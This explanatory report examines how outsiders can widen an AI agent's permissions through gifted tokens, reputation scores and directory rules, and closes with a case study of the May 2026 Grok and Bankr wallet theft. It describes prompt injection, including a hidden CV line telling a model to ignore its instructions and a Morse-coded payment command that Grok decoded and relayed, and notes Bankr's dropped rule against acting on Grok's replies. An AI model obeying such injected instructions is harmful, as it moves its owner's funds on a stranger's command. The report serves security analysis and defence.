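# How third parties can widen an AI agent's authority through tokens, reputation scores and registry entries, and who can change an agent's permissions

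## How an agent's permissions come to depend on records that others can write

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as sending a payment, editing a file or calling another program. Its owner is the person or organisation it acts for, who has the right to set its limits. Its authority is the set of actions that the surrounding systems will carry out at its request. In many systems, part of that authority depends on records attached to the agent's account, such as a membership token, a rating or a directory entry. Other people can often change these records, and doing so may give the agent powers that its owner never chose.

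Agents act through accounts. When a bank, a company network or a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers keep jointly) receives a request from an account, it checks what that account may do, whether a person or a program uses it. On a blockchain the account is a wallet, which holds tokens and can sign transfers of them. A token is a unit on the ledger that may stand for money, a vote or a membership. The documentation page *Ethereum accounts* describes two kinds of account on the Ethereum blockchain, one that anyone with the private keys controls and one that code controls. Both can receive, hold and send tokens. Base, another blockchain network, says an agent with a wallet can hold tokens, send and receive payments, and sign messages. An ordinary transfer to a key-controlled wallet needs only the sender's signature and the recipient's address, and the recipient cannot refuse it,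 so strangers can add to what the wallet holds.

Non-fungible tokens (NFTs) are unique tokens that people use as membership cards or identity records. A registry is a shared list that records who an agent is, where others can reach it or what it offers. A reputation score is a number computed from others' feedback about an agent. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for putting such records on Ethereum, so that agents from different organisations can find and trust one another without earlier dealings. Singh (2026) summarises its three registries: one records who an agent is, another what its clients say about it, and the third whether independent validators checked its work.

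### Owner grants and derived entitlements

An owner grant is a permission that the owner has explicitly given to the agent. In their survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) define a grant as a delegation of part of the user's authority under stated conditions. They distinguish it from an approval, by which a user or reviewer confirms a sensitive operation or expands the grant. Both are decisions about this agent, made by someone with the right to make them.

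A derived entitlement is a permission that a system works out from a record, and nobody need have considered the agent. The records attached to an account at a given moment make up its account state. The relying party is the system or agent that reads a record and decides what to allow based on it, and a writer is any party able to change the record. Zhou and Zhang observe that information can properly influence an agent's decision without granting authority. For example, a trusted directory may supply the evidence that identifies the right recipient of a report, but it has no authority to approve a wider disclosure. A system that uses derived entitlements is designed to treat the record as an approval, so anyone who can write the record can, in effect, approve.

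Building systems this way is useful because an administrator can write a rule once ("nurses in cardiology may view heart patients' records") without knowing in advance who will turn up. Security engineers call the general approach attribute-based access control. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind (2026), recommends something similar for agents. For routine tasks with low stakes, its framework allows standing permissions based on membership of an organisation, a current safety certificate or a reputation score above a threshold. For healthcare and critical infrastructure, it instead recommends access that lasts only as long as the task, with human approval where appropriate. The proposal is safe to the extent that someone has judged the stakes correctly, and the stakes depend on what the record gives access to as well as on the task.

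Company networks already tie permissions to records in this way. In Microsoft Entra ID, a directory that organisations use to manage accounts, an administrator can define a group by a rule instead of a list of names. According to Microsoft, when a user's attributes change, the service processes the group rules again and adds or removes members accordingly. An agent in Entra can have its own user account. The blog post *Microsoft Entra agent users can join your dynamic groups* (2026) reports that a newly created agent user matched a common rule for "all member users" within minutes. That rule requires only that the account exist and have the type "Member". No attacker was involved, and the rule predated agent accounts. Membership of such a group can bring software licences and access to applications and shared files, although agent users cannot join groups that carry administrative roles.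 The test evaluated the rule without changing any real group, so it shows only that the agent matched, and the resulting access will vary between organisations.

Tenable's *Dynamic Group Featuring an Exploitable Rule* describes how an attacker can use a guest account to join groups in an organisation's directory. The guest may have a home directory elsewhere. If the attacker administers that home directory, they can edit the guest's attributes there, for instance by putting "admin" in the display name, and the guest then joins any group whose membership rule matches that word. A known attack tool has included a function for finding exploitable groups since late 2024. The attacker in this scenario already controls the account, but with agents the same weakness can let an attacker widen the permissions of somebody else's account.

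### A model of widening

Write G for the set of actions in the owner's grants, s for the account state, and D(s) for the entitlements that a system derives from that state. Many systems then allow

G ∪ D(s),

the union of the two sets: an action goes through if it appears in either. An outsider can widen the agent's authority when they can make some change to the account state, from s to s′, such that D(s′) contains an action that was not in G ∪ D(s).

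Suppose a wallet platform recognises three actions: read (look up balances), swap (exchange one token for another inside the wallet) and transfer (send tokens to someone else). The owner grants the agent read and swap. The platform also lets members swap and transfer, and it records membership with a flag that is 1 if the wallet holds a membership token and 0 otherwise.

| Membership flag | Owner grants, G | Derived entitlements, D(s) | Allowed, G ∪ D(s) |
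|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | read, swap | none | read, swap |
| 1 | read, swap | swap, transfer | read, swap, transfer |

If only the owner can obtain the token, only the owner can move the agent from the upper row to the lower. But if anyone can send the token to the wallet, a stranger can make that change, which adds one action, transfer, to what the agent may do. Members may also swap, but the agent could already do that. If the owner had granted transfer at the start, the token would not have added any permissions.

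The owner in this example left transfer out of the grants, perhaps on purpose, but the omission had no effect. In a union, leaving an action out of G does not forbid it, because D(s) can still supply it. (Other ways of combining the two sets avoid this.) The owner also cannot learn the real limit by looking at what the agent may do today. That limit is G together with D(s′) for every state s′ that outsiders can bring about. In the example, it includes transfer even while the flag is 0.

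The relying party controls the rule D and can change it without changing the record. Bankr, a service that trades tokens on written commands, sells a "Club" subscription that allows 1,000 messages a day. Its support page describes the NFTs from the original Club launch as commemorative collectibles that do not grant membership. A change to the rule can therefore end the access a token grants while the token stays in the wallet, and an owner who audits only the wallet's contents will not see the difference.

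When permissions depend on a single flag, anyone can check for widening by listing both states, but larger systems are harder to check. In computer security, the question of whether a subject can ever acquire a particular right to an object is called the safety problem. In *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved that no algorithm can decide it for every protection system, under what they called surprisingly weak assumptions, though algorithms exist for restricted cases. The theorem doesn't rule out checking a particular wallet platform, but it gives designers a reason to keep the rules few and simple if they want to know what an outsider can reach.

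### What an agent may do, has the means to do, and is told to do

Accounts of agent thefts often fail to distinguish permission, means and instruction. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) separates an agent's authority (the effects the surrounding system will permit on the user's behalf) from its competence (what it can infer or plan) and its affordances (the actions its software lets it express, such as deploying code through a tool). Competence and affordances are means. An agent can have a transfer tool and know how to use it on a platform that rejects every transfer it requests. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires that an agent's authority not grow merely because it acquires or discovers a technical capability. Platforms can blur this distinction. If a service enforces a permission by withholding the tool,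 a membership token that gives the agent the tool also gives it the permission.

Whatever its permissions, an agent can take instructions from people who have no right to give them. Prompt injection means placing text where an AI model will read it, so that the model follows the writer's instructions instead of its owner's. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview, and the model may comply.

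Language models are vulnerable to prompt injection because they have no separate channel for commands. The recruiter's instruction and the candidate's CV reach the model as one stretch of text, and the model predicts the next word or piece of a word from all of it. Databases once had a similar problem telling data from instructions, which programmers fixed with queries that keep the two apart. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, doubts that prompt injection will ever be fixed as completely. Developers can train models to give priority to their real instructions, or can mark outside material as data, but these measures make attacks harder, not impossible. He advises designers to assume that an attacker can coerce the system into using its tools, and to judge the possible damage by what the attacker could do with direct access to them.

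On that test, every action added to an agent's authority increases the harm that an injected instruction can do. While the wallet's membership flag is 0, a hidden message telling the agent to send all its tokens to a certain address has no effect, because the platform rejects the transfer. Once the flag is 1, the same message can cause a theft. An attacker usually needs both the permission and the message, and an outsider can supply them separately by sending a token to the wallet and later getting the agent to read the message. If the owner has already granted transfers, the attacker needs only the message. Reports of the Grok and Bankr transfer of May 2026, including CryptoSlate's *Grok’s crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet*, describe this combination of a membership NFT and a hostile instruction.

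### Power over the owner's assets and power over other people's

The membership flag gave the agent more power over its owner's money, but reputation scores often affect what other parties let an agent do. Tomašev and colleagues describe "graduated authority", under which agents with little trust face caps on transaction value and compulsory oversight, while agents with a high reputation work with minimal intervention. If a seller applies such a cap to the agents that trade with it, someone who inflates an agent's score raises the amount the seller will risk on that agent. The agent gets no further access to its owner's money, and the seller bears the loss if the score was false.

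In the model, each relying party has its own rule D over its own resources, and the owner's grants do not protect those resources. The owner may even inflate the score, in which case the owner consents to everything and the seller is the one deceived. Zhang and Zhang raise a related problem with evidence in general, which is that an agent partly controls its own privileges when its own session produces the test results or task history that justify more authority.

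A single record can affect both an agent's authority over its owner's resources and its access to other people's. If the wallet platform and the seller use the same score, a burst of favourable ratings could raise both the agent's spending limit on its owner's funds and the credit that strangers extend to it. Inside a company, the same organisation commonly owns the agent and the files, so an unexpected group membership exposes that organisation in both roles.

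### The confused deputy

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its powers. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, kept usage statistics in a file in its home directory, SYSX. To let it write to that file, the staff gave the compiler a licence to write anywhere in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the billing file, which happened to be in SYSX. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it overwrite the company's billing records.

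Hardy traced the problem to the compiler's two sources of authority. It used its own licence to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but had no way to specify which one it was using. The code was correct until the staff added the licence. A new system call that let the compiler switch between two "hats" helped until some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, references that both identify a file and authorise their holder to use it. A user who wants output in a file must then give the compiler a capability for that file, so a user without one for the billing file cannot direct output there.

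Prompt injection closely resembles Hardy's case, which is why David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" deputies. Changing the records behind an agent's permissions is a different kind of attack. At Tymshare, the staff gave the compiler its power over SYSX, and the user only misdirected that power. A stranger who sends a membership token to an agent's wallet changes the agent's powers, whether or not the stranger later misdirects them. The agent then holds more authority than its owner chose, even if no hostile text could fool it.

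The usual safeguard for delegation does not prevent this either. Tomašev and colleagues call for attenuation: an agent that delegates part of a task should pass on only the permissions that part requires, so that authority can shrink along the chain but never grow. The sender of a membership token passes on no permission, because they never had the right to move the owner's funds. The platform's rule grants the agent that right when it receives the token.

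## Tokens, memberships and deposits that unlock functions

Many online services decide what a user may do by looking at the tokens in the user's wallet. Developers call this token gating, and a typical service goes through four steps:

1. The user connects a wallet and signs a message, which proves that they control its keys.
2. The service asks the token's contract (the program on the blockchain that keeps the token's records) how many tokens that address holds.
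3. It compares the number with a rule, such as "at least one membership NFT" or "at least 100 tokens".
4. If the balance satisfies the rule, the service switches on the extra functions. It may repeat the check later and switch them off again.

The signature shows who controls the wallet, but the service does not check how the tokens got there or whether the owner wanted the functions they unlock.

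Unlock Protocol's *All Features*, which lists what its membership NFT software can do, includes both front-end and back-end gates. For users without the required membership, a front-end gate hides buttons on a web page, while a back-end gate makes the server refuse the request. An agent that sends its requests straight to the server bypasses the front-end gate.

A service that unlocks functions by checking token balances needs no database of accounts and passwords, because the ledger already records who holds which tokens. Anyone can read a balance at almost no cost, so a shop can offer a discount to a club's members without any arrangement with the club. Griffin AI's *Griffin Premium v1 is LIVE* (2025) promises customers of its AI agents a better tier with no sign-up or subscription. Customers also keep their tokens. VECTRA's *Hodl Token* describes a similar scheme in which the service reads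 the balance and never moves anything. An unrequested gift of membership is usually harmless to someone who operates their own wallet, but it becomes a risk when an agent operates the wallet and the membership unlocks a function that applies to the owner's money.

### Why a wallet cannot refuse a token

A token's contract, not the holder's wallet, stores the list of addresses and balances. A transfer changes two entries on that list, and the recipient's account takes no part in it. An ordinary key-controlled account could not take part anyway, because it has no code to run when a token arrives, as Ethereum's *EIP-7561* points out.

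Accounts controlled by code can sometimes refuse tokens. *ERC-721* (Entriken, Shirley and colleagues, 2018), the standard that most NFTs on Ethereum follow, offers two kinds of transfer. The "safe" kind checks whether the recipient's address has code. If it does, the token contract calls a function there, known as a receiving hook, and cancels the transfer unless the hook returns an agreed value. The plain kind skips the hook, and the sender chooses which kind to use, so a contract wallet can still receive an NFT that its hook would reject. The same can happen when a new token is minted, because the standard leaves minting to each contract's developer, who may leave the check out.

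Ethereum's *ERC-1155 Multi Token Standard*, which lets one contract manage many types of token, is stricter. Its standard transfers and minting always call the hook when the recipient is a contract. The hook receives the sender's address, the token type and the amount, so a developer could write one that accepts tokens only from approved senders. The standard forbids calling the hook on ordinary accounts, so nothing changes for them.

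Even under ERC-1155, a contract wallet cannot reliably refuse tokens by leaving out the hook. Standard transfers will fail, but a token's developer may add a non-standard transfer function that goes ahead regardless. OpenZeppelin's reusable contract code runs the acceptance check only if the recipient has code at that moment. Some wallets have a known address before their code is deployed, and tokens sent there in the meantime arrive unchecked. The hook was mainly meant to prevent lost tokens. Entriken and colleagues warn that NFTs may be permanently lost if they go to an address that cannot handle them. A hook that accepts every token prevents that loss but also lets strangers send tokens to the wallet.

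Sending tokens to strangers is also easy. thirdweb's *Airdrop ERC1155* describes a ready-made contract that sends NFTs to a list of addresses without requiring the recipients to claim them. ERC-20, the older standard for interchangeable tokens such as currencies, has no receiving hook.

### Who can trigger an unlock

If a service requires one membership NFT, anyone who holds a transferable one can send it to the agent's wallet, as in the Grok and Bankr case. The issuer can usually create one directly in the wallet. Unlock Protocol supports bulk airdrops and lets people renew other people's memberships. If an owner lets a membership lapse to end a permission, someone else could renew it.

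When functions unlock at a minimum token balance, often in several tiers, anyone who can buy enough of the token can unlock them. Some services require more than a balance. In ChainGPT's *Tier System and Benefits*, users earn a tier by staking tokens (locking them up with the service), so a transfer to someone's wallet does not by itself raise their tier.

Gifted subscriptions on ordinary websites often take effect only after the recipient accepts them. Patreon's *How to gift memberships to other fans* explains that the buyer gets a link, and that the membership starts only when the recipient logs in and claims it. A gift can move an existing member to a higher tier immediately. It can also move them to a lower tier, and they may then lose access to some posts until the gift ends or they cancel it. A stranger can't impose such a gift unless an agent runs the account and claims every gift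 it receives.

Prepaid credits mainly affect how much an agent can do, rather than what kinds of thing it can do. AITECH's *Powered by $ACN* describes Agent Forge, a service that charges each workflow run to a prepaid balance and warns the user when the balance gets too low to continue. Some owners will treat a small balance as a spending limit, but this works only if the service does not let third parties add to the balance. It generally does not work on a blockchain, because anyone can send money to a wallet. A stranger's deposit could restart an agent that had stopped because it could no longer pay network fees, even though the deposit would not change the agent's permissions.

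Tokens can also carry votes. At ChainGPT, any holder may take part in decisions, but only top-tier members may submit proposals. Many voting tokens let holders delegate their votes to any address, and the recipient's approval is not required, so a stranger can increase an agent's voting power without transferring any tokens. Those votes may govern other people's assets. On the lending service Aave, for example, changes to the underlying contracts require a vote by the token holders' organisation, according to The Block's *Aave says on-chain wallet address censorship would require DAO consensus* (2022).

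### What a tier costs an outsider

When Griffin AI's scheme launched in October 2025, any connected wallet with at least 100 GAIN, the company's token, had Premium status. Premium raised the daily allowance from 150 to 250 credits and let users run a set of agents that others could only see. The service checked the balance at login and during use.

CoinGecko's *Griffin AI* shows GAIN trading between about $0.0007 and $0.0010 over a week in late July 2026. If the company kept the threshold when it moved GAIN to a new contract, Premium status cost 7 to 10 cents that week, plus a network fee. At the new contract's highest price, it would have cost $2.77. Griffin AI set the threshold as a number of tokens, so the price of an unrequested upgrade fell with the token's price.

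For those few cents, a stranger could give a wallet 100 more credits a day for as long as the tokens stayed in it. This is not obviously dangerous, because the announced benefits are more computing power and deeper analysis, with no new power over the wallet's funds. Griffin AI would lose the most, because it has to supply the computing.

The sums look different if a tier unlocks transfers. Let C be the cost of the missing tokens, V the value of everything else in the wallet, and q the chance that the agent eventually obeys a hostile instruction to send it all away. A successful attacker gets the gifted tokens back along with the rest. Leaving fees and effort aside, the attack pays on average when

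q(V + C) > C, or equivalently q > C / (V + C).

If each attempt costs 10 cents (C) and a success is worth $1,000 (V), an attacker breaks even by succeeding about once in 10,000 tries, so the cost is too low to deter attacks.

VECTRA sets its tiers as shares of the token's total supply, starting at 0.5%. For GAIN, that would be about 2.6 million tokens, worth roughly $1,950 at CoinGecko's valuation of the whole supply. An attack on the same $1,000 wallet would then have to succeed about two times in three to break even, while an attack on a $100,000 wallet would have to succeed only about two times in a hundred. A high threshold therefore protects small wallets much better than large ones, and it also shuts out most honest customers.

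An owner who notices unwanted tokens can normally send them away, and Griffin AI says this ends Premium status instantly. VECTRA allows a grace period of 72 hours in its two lower tiers and seven days in the highest, which helps customers whose balance dips but also keeps the functions on for days after an owner removes the tokens.

### Tokens that need consent and tokens that cannot move

The common token standards let holders approve who may take tokens out of their accounts. In *Standards for a consent token*, a post on an Ethereum developers' forum, Eric suggested also requiring a recipient's consent before anyone can send them a token. He was concerned about harassment, but the same rule would stop a stranger from changing an agent's permissions by sending it a token without consent.

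Several later proposals deal with "soulbound" tokens, which stay with one account. This restriction alone does not protect against unwanted grants, because an issuer can bind a token to an account without asking the recipient first unless the design separately requires consent.

*ERC-5192* (Daubenschütz and Anders, 2022) adds only a lock. While a token is locked, every function that would transfer it must fail. A stranger who holds a locked membership token therefore cannot pass it to an agent, so only the issuer, or someone who can get the issuer to mint one, can give the agent such a token. But the standard does not require the recipient's consent to minting, and the lock may even make things worse for the agent's owner, who cannot send an unwanted token away.

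Under Ethereum's *ERC-5484* standard, the issuer is supposed to show the receiver the token's details and get a signature before issuing it. However, the standard's interface has no function that checks the signature, so an issuer can mint the token without one. The standard also fixes in advance who may burn (destroy) the token: the issuer, the holder, both or neither. If only the issuer or neither may burn it, the holder cannot get rid of it.

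Under Ethereum's *EIP-4973*, also known as ERC-4973, an issuer can give someone a token only by supplying the recipient's valid signature on an agreement that names both parties and describes the token. Otherwise, the function fails. The holder can remove the token at any time. Otterspace's *Introducing fully consensual minting with Badges* describes a membership system on this basis, in which the issuer and the recipient must both agree before a badge appears.

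This stops an unwanted grant, with two qualifications. First, a signature proves only that someone used the wallet's key. If the agent holds that key, an injected instruction might cause it to sign, so ensuring the owner's consent requires a key the agent can't use or an acceptance step outside its control. Second, EIP-4973 requires that a removed token can be attached again with the same parameters, and the signed agreement has no expiry date, so an issuer who kept the old signature could apparently put the token back.

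Under Ethereum's *ERC-5516*, by contrast, the issuer can assign a token to many people at once without asking them. Any holder can renounce the token, and the issuer can then never give it to that address again. The issuer can still create a new token with a different description and assign that. Whether renouncing ends a permission therefore depends on whether the relying party accepts only that particular token or any token from the issuer.

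| Standard | Can a stranger who holds the token send it to the agent? | Can the issuer assign it without the recipient's signature? | Can the recipient get rid of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERC-721 | Yes | Yes, unless the developer prevents it | Yes, by sending it elsewhere |
| ERC-5192, locked | No | Yes | Only if the developer adds a way to burn it |
| ERC-5484 | No | The text forbids it, but the interface does not check | Depends on the burn rights |
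| ERC-5516 | No | Yes | Yes, permanently for that token |
| EIP-4973 | No | No | Yes, but the issuer may be able to reattach it |

### Unwanted assets that take functions away

An unwanted asset can also reduce what an account may do. The model in the previous section needs one more term for this. Let N(s) be the set of actions that a service refuses because of something in the account state. The service then allows

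(G ∪ D(s)) \ N(s),

which means everything in the owner's grants or the derived entitlements, minus whatever is in N(s). An outsider who can add to N(s) can block actions that the owner explicitly granted.

This happened to people's wallets in August 2022. Tornado Cash is a mixing service, which pools cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. On 8 August OFAC (2022), the US Treasury's sanctions office, added it to the sanctions list. Someone then used it to send small sums to well-known people, including the television host Jimmy Fallon and Brian Armstrong, the head of the exchange Coinbase. By 13 August the security firm PeckShield had counted more than 600 recipients of 0.1 ether each, according to an alert reproduced in BlockTempo's *Over 600 addresses received 0.1 ETH from Tornado Cash* (2022). Each payment was worth about $190 at the exchange rate used in Blockworks'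 *DeFi Web Apps Block Users Hit by Tornado Cash ‘Dust Attack’*, which gives the amount as 0.01 ether, apparently by mistake.

Some recipients then found they could not use Aave's website. Justin Sun, the founder of the Tron blockchain, posted a screenshot of the block on 12 August, and the newsletter writer Anthony Sassano reported the same problem. Blockworks says the websites of the exchanges Uniswap and Balancer reportedly blocked users too. Aave lifted its blocks within about a day. The Block reported on 15 August that Aave blamed a misconfigured connection to its data supplier, TRM Labs. The blocks affected only the website, so anyone who could reach Aave's contracts another way, such as an agent with suitable software, could still use them.

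The exchange dYdX had a related problem a few days earlier. Blockworks reported that dYdX had blocked many accounts because some of their funds, in many cases "even immaterial amounts", had passed through Tornado Cash at some time. The blocks affected many customers who had never used Tornado Cash themselves. dYdX said on 10 August that it had fixed the problem. It attributed the blocks to the history of the funds, so they are not clear evidence of deliberate unsolicited transfers.

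TRM Labs explained that platforms commonly blocked any address that had dealt with a sanctioned one because they assumed both sides had chosen the transaction. That assumption failed with Tornado Cash, which let a user send funds to any address without the recipient's involvement. TRM Labs supplied the data, but each platform decided which kinds of contact and what size of payment would trigger a block. A platform could block only the sanctioned addresses, so that a stranger's payment couldn't get another address blocked, or it could ignore sums below some minimum, which would make the attack more expensive.

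Platforms had a legal reason to be cautious. In guidance of 13 September 2022, reproduced in Crowdfund Insider's *US Department of Treasury, Office of Foreign Assets Control, Posts FAQ* (2022), OFAC said its regulations technically applied to these unsolicited payments, but that it would not prioritise action against people who reported them late. Recipients still had to file a report and might need a licence to deal with the money, as the law firm Ropes & Gray noted in *OFAC Issues FAQs to Clarify Tornado Cash Sanctions*.

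A US appeals court ruled in November 2024 that OFAC had exceeded its powers, and the Treasury took Tornado Cash off the list on 21 March 2025, according to Steptoe's *Treasury Department Delists Tornado Cash Following the Fifth Circuit’s Decision*. Payments from Tornado Cash no longer create this problem, but if a service blocks accounts for receiving money from any listed address, a stranger can still get a customer blocked by sending such a payment. An agent whose owner is not watching is more exposed than Sun or Sassano, who noticed the block and complained in public. The agent might fail to repay a loan on time because of the block.

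## The Grok and Bankr wallet transfer of May 2026

On 4 May 2026 an attacker obtained 3 billion tokens from a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. Most reports say the attacker had first sent the wallet a membership NFT, which enabled it to make transfers. If so, an outsider supplied both the permission and the instruction for the transfer. The theft is well documented, but there is much less evidence for the claim about the NFT, and some of Bankr's own documentation suggests otherwise.

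### How Grok came to have a wallet

Bankr takes commands on its website and through several messaging services. On X, users tag @bankrbot in a post. Bankr creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, including Grok's. CryptoSlate reported that Bankr's co-founder, who posts as 0xDeployer, said that whoever controls the X account controls the wallet, and that staff at Bankr and xAI do not control it. This works for a person because they decide what to post. But Grok writes public replies to strangers, so anyone who got it to post a suitable command might be able to spend from its wallet.

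On 7 March 2025 a user asked Grok to name a new token. Grok suggested DebtReliefBot (DRB), and the user created it through Bankr. DRB reached a market value of $38 million within three days, according to Peaster (2025) in *The Bankr $DRB Surge*. Grok's wallet received part of every trade as a creator's fee, and ForkLog's *Bankr Developers Disable Token Creation for Grok* reports that these fees soon totalled more than $500,000. Skills.sh's *Pro Rata Bankr Club Airdrop* explains that creators can receive such fees partly in the new token itself, which may be how the wallet came to hold billions of DRB.

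Later on 7 March, a user got Grok to release about 4 ether of the fees. Bankr then stopped responding to Grok, which 0xDeployer said was meant to protect its future fees. ForkLog instead links the decision to the 17 tokens that users had created with Grok's help, though it also quotes the developer's view that Grok was not built to look after a wallet. Fees kept coming in after the block. Peaster reports at least $600,000 more and says nobody knew whether X's staff would do anything with it.

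0xDeployer said after the theft that this block had been a hardcoded rule to ignore Grok's replies, meant to stop one language model from passing injected instructions to another. Bankr's developers left the rule out when they rewrote the agent. Neither CryptoSlate nor BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* gives the date of the rewrite, so it is unclear how long the wallet was exposed.

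### The transfer and the partial return

The attacker posted a payment instruction in Morse code, which Grok decoded and repeated in a public reply that tagged @bankrbot. Bankr treated the reply as a valid command and sent the 3 billion DRB to the attacker's address on the Base network. John, in *A Free NFT, a Vanishing Post, and $174K Gone From Grok’s Wallet*, gives the transaction's identifier and block number, 45543997, so anyone can look up the transfer on the public ledger. The original post is harder to check because the attacker deleted it. MEXC's *X user tricks Grok and Bankrbot into sending $200K using Morse code* (2026), a repost of an article from the news site Cryptopolitan, takes its wording of the post from Grok's answers to later questions.

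Estimates of the value mostly run from $150,000 to $200,000. BeInCrypto puts the loss at roughly $150,000 but values the tokens at nearly $174,000 at the time of the transfer. The blockchain security firm SlowMist valued them at $174,570, according to BitcoinWorld's *SlowMist Reports $174K AI Agent Exploit on Base Chain*. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* gives a range of $150,000 to $200,000, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) gives $200,000. The wallet maker imToken cites $204,000 from a security report by its competitor MetaMask.

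All these figures are for the same number of tokens, so they imply prices between 0.0050 and 0.0068 cents per token. Some of the difference may arise because the sources took the price at different times. MEXC reports that the attacker sold quickly into a thinly traded market, and that DRB's price crashed and then recovered. The attacker may therefore have received less than any of these valuations.

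0xDeployer said 80% of the funds had been returned. SlowMist gave a range of 80–88%, and MEXC reports that all of the funds were returned to Grok's wallet, in ether and the dollar-linked token USDC. If SlowMist's valuation and range are right, about $21,000 to $35,000 was still missing.

The parties also disagreed about how to describe the missing part. SlowMist called it an unofficial bug bounty, the kind of reward companies pay people who report security flaws. The DRB Task Force, which spoke for the token's community, called the whole affair theft. It said the attacker offered to return 80% only after community members had obtained his personal details. 0xDeployer said Bankr would discuss the remaining 20% with the DRB community, but the reports from that week don't record an outcome.

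It is unclear whether the DRB community was the right party to ask. If nobody at xAI administered the wallet, no person was acting as its owner. Bankr said it neither held the wallet's keys nor had custody of it, but SlowMist described it as a custodial wallet that Bankr had generated. HivemindOS's *Bankr Documentation*, a copy of Bankr's developer documentation from June 2026, explains that another company, Privy, signs subscription payments from such wallets on the user's behalf. Regardless of who stored the keys on 4 May, a command that Bankr accepted was enough to obtain a signature.

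### What the membership NFT did

The story of the gift was circulating on the day of the theft. MEXC reports that the attacker sent Grok's wallet a Bankr Club membership NFT, in "Ethereum and Base versions", and that this allowed transfers, swaps and other actions. It adds that without the NFT, the wallet had only a limited ability to make transfers by itself. BeInCrypto and imToken give much the same account, as does the AI Incident Database, which qualifies it with "reportedly". John attributes the claim that the gift unlocked Bankr's tools to an X user called Jeremybtc, whom she does not connect with Bankr. Several of these accounts may be based on the same few posts, so their agreement adds little support for the claim.

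CryptoSlate instead reports that the attacker "identified" a membership NFT in the wallet before the theft, which suggests that it was already there. The Russian outlet The Insider repeats this, citing CryptoSlate. The two versions agree that the NFT widened the wallet's transfer rights but differ on whether the attacker put it there. If someone else sent it, perhaps as a harmless gift, the attacker exploited a permission that a stranger had created earlier. Both versions could also be true if the attacker sent the NFT earlier and then checked that it had arrived.

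In a public explanation quoted by BeInCrypto, Bankr blamed prompt injection and didn't mention an NFT. 0xDeployer blamed the missing block, in posts reported by BeInCrypto and CryptoSlate. The one claim that Bankr confirmed the gift comes from Mehta (2026), *Encoded Prompt Injection*, which cites a post-mortem by Bankrbot but doesn't quote the passage. Mehta, a co-founder of the security company Cequence, also writes that the NFT opened a second route to the transfer tools, bypassing the block of March 2025. This is hard to reconcile with 0xDeployer's account, in which the block was already gone.

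SlowMist's analysis gives some support to the idea that membership mattered. According to BitcoinWorld's summary, it found that a user could get high-risk permissions just by activating a membership feature. The summary does not say who activated it for Grok's wallet, or whether that required an NFT. According to John, Grok also posted on X about the NFT's arrival, but this is poor evidence because a chatbot describing its own wallet may only be repeating what other users had posted.

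The ledger could settle part of this, because it would record any transfer of the NFT with its date and the sender's address, as it does for the DRB transfer. None of these accounts cites a transaction for the NFT. skills.sh lists the address of the Club's NFT contract on Base (beginning 0x9fab and ending ce82), so a gift on Base would appear among that contract's transfers to Grok's wallet before block 45543997. A gift on Ethereum would need a separate search. Neither search would show what Bankr's software did when it found the NFT, because Bankr kept that rule on its own systems.

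The other half of the evidence is Bankr's access rules, which have changed over time. An undated guide from Bankless, a cryptocurrency newsletter, describes what seem to be earlier terms, under which free users got 10 messages a day and Club members paid $20 a month for unlimited requests and priority in replies on X. In April 2026, shortly before the theft, a separate project called BankrStrategy described Club NFTs as "the membership pass" to Bankr's services. Because this was third-party promotional copy, it shows what some people believed about the NFTs but doesn't establish how Bankr's software treated them.

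The developer documentation of June 2026 sets out three kinds of access:

| | Free | Club | Max Mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Nothing | $20 a month or $198 a year | Prepaid credits, charged by use |
| Messages a day | 5, on the website only | 1,000 | No fixed limit |
| AI model | Basic | Basic | User's choice, including the most expensive |

According to Bankr's documentation, free users could already make transfers on the website. On X, however, Bankr silently ignored anyone without Club membership. Both the documentation and Bankr's support page note that the original Club NFTs do not confer membership. But according to the support page, free users have no access to the agent unless they join the Club or buy credits. Bankr's own descriptions were still inconsistent a month after the theft, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on either.

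If the developer documentation also describes the rules of early May, membership would have determined whether Bankr acted on commands from X, not whether the wallet could make transfers, since free users could make them too. For a person, using X is a convenience, but Grok could only give commands by posting, so opening that channel would have had the same effect as granting it transfers. This would explain why people thought the NFT had "unlocked" transfers even though the documentation lists them as free.

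Under the same rules, however, an original Club NFT would not have opened the channel. Grok's account would have needed a paid subscription, perhaps credits, or some special treatment by Bankr. Otherwise the rules must have been different on 4 May, or the NFT was a later kind, which the note about "the initial drop" does not cover. Bankr may well have stopped honouring the NFTs because of the theft, but it could equally have done so months earlier, when it moved to monthly subscriptions. Bankless's guide shows that these were already on sale under the older terms. Nobody outside the company can tell without a dated copy of the rules from before the theft.

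Transfers on Grok's instruction did not at first require the Club membership NFT. When Grok released the 4 ether in March 2025, Bankr was still preparing to launch the Club, according to Peaster. Bankr may have added this requirement later, but the reports that the NFT unlocked transfers do not include a date for the change.

The ledger confirms the DRB transfer, and Bankr has admitted that the block was missing. The wallet probably held a Club NFT, since accounts that disagree on other points agree on this one. The claim that the theft depended on the NFT is an inference, mostly from reports that trace back to social media posts. It remains unknown who sent the NFT, when it arrived, and whether Bankr treated it as membership on 4 May.

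### Which check would have stopped the transfer

Several things had to go right for the attacker, and a check on almost any of them might have prevented the loss.

| Step | Possible check | Would it have stopped this transfer? |
|---|---|---|
| Bankr creates a wallet for Grok's account | Create one only when the account's operator asks | Yes, unless xAI had asked for a wallet |
| The wallet receives a membership NFT | Require the operator to accept the membership | Only if the transfer depended on membership |
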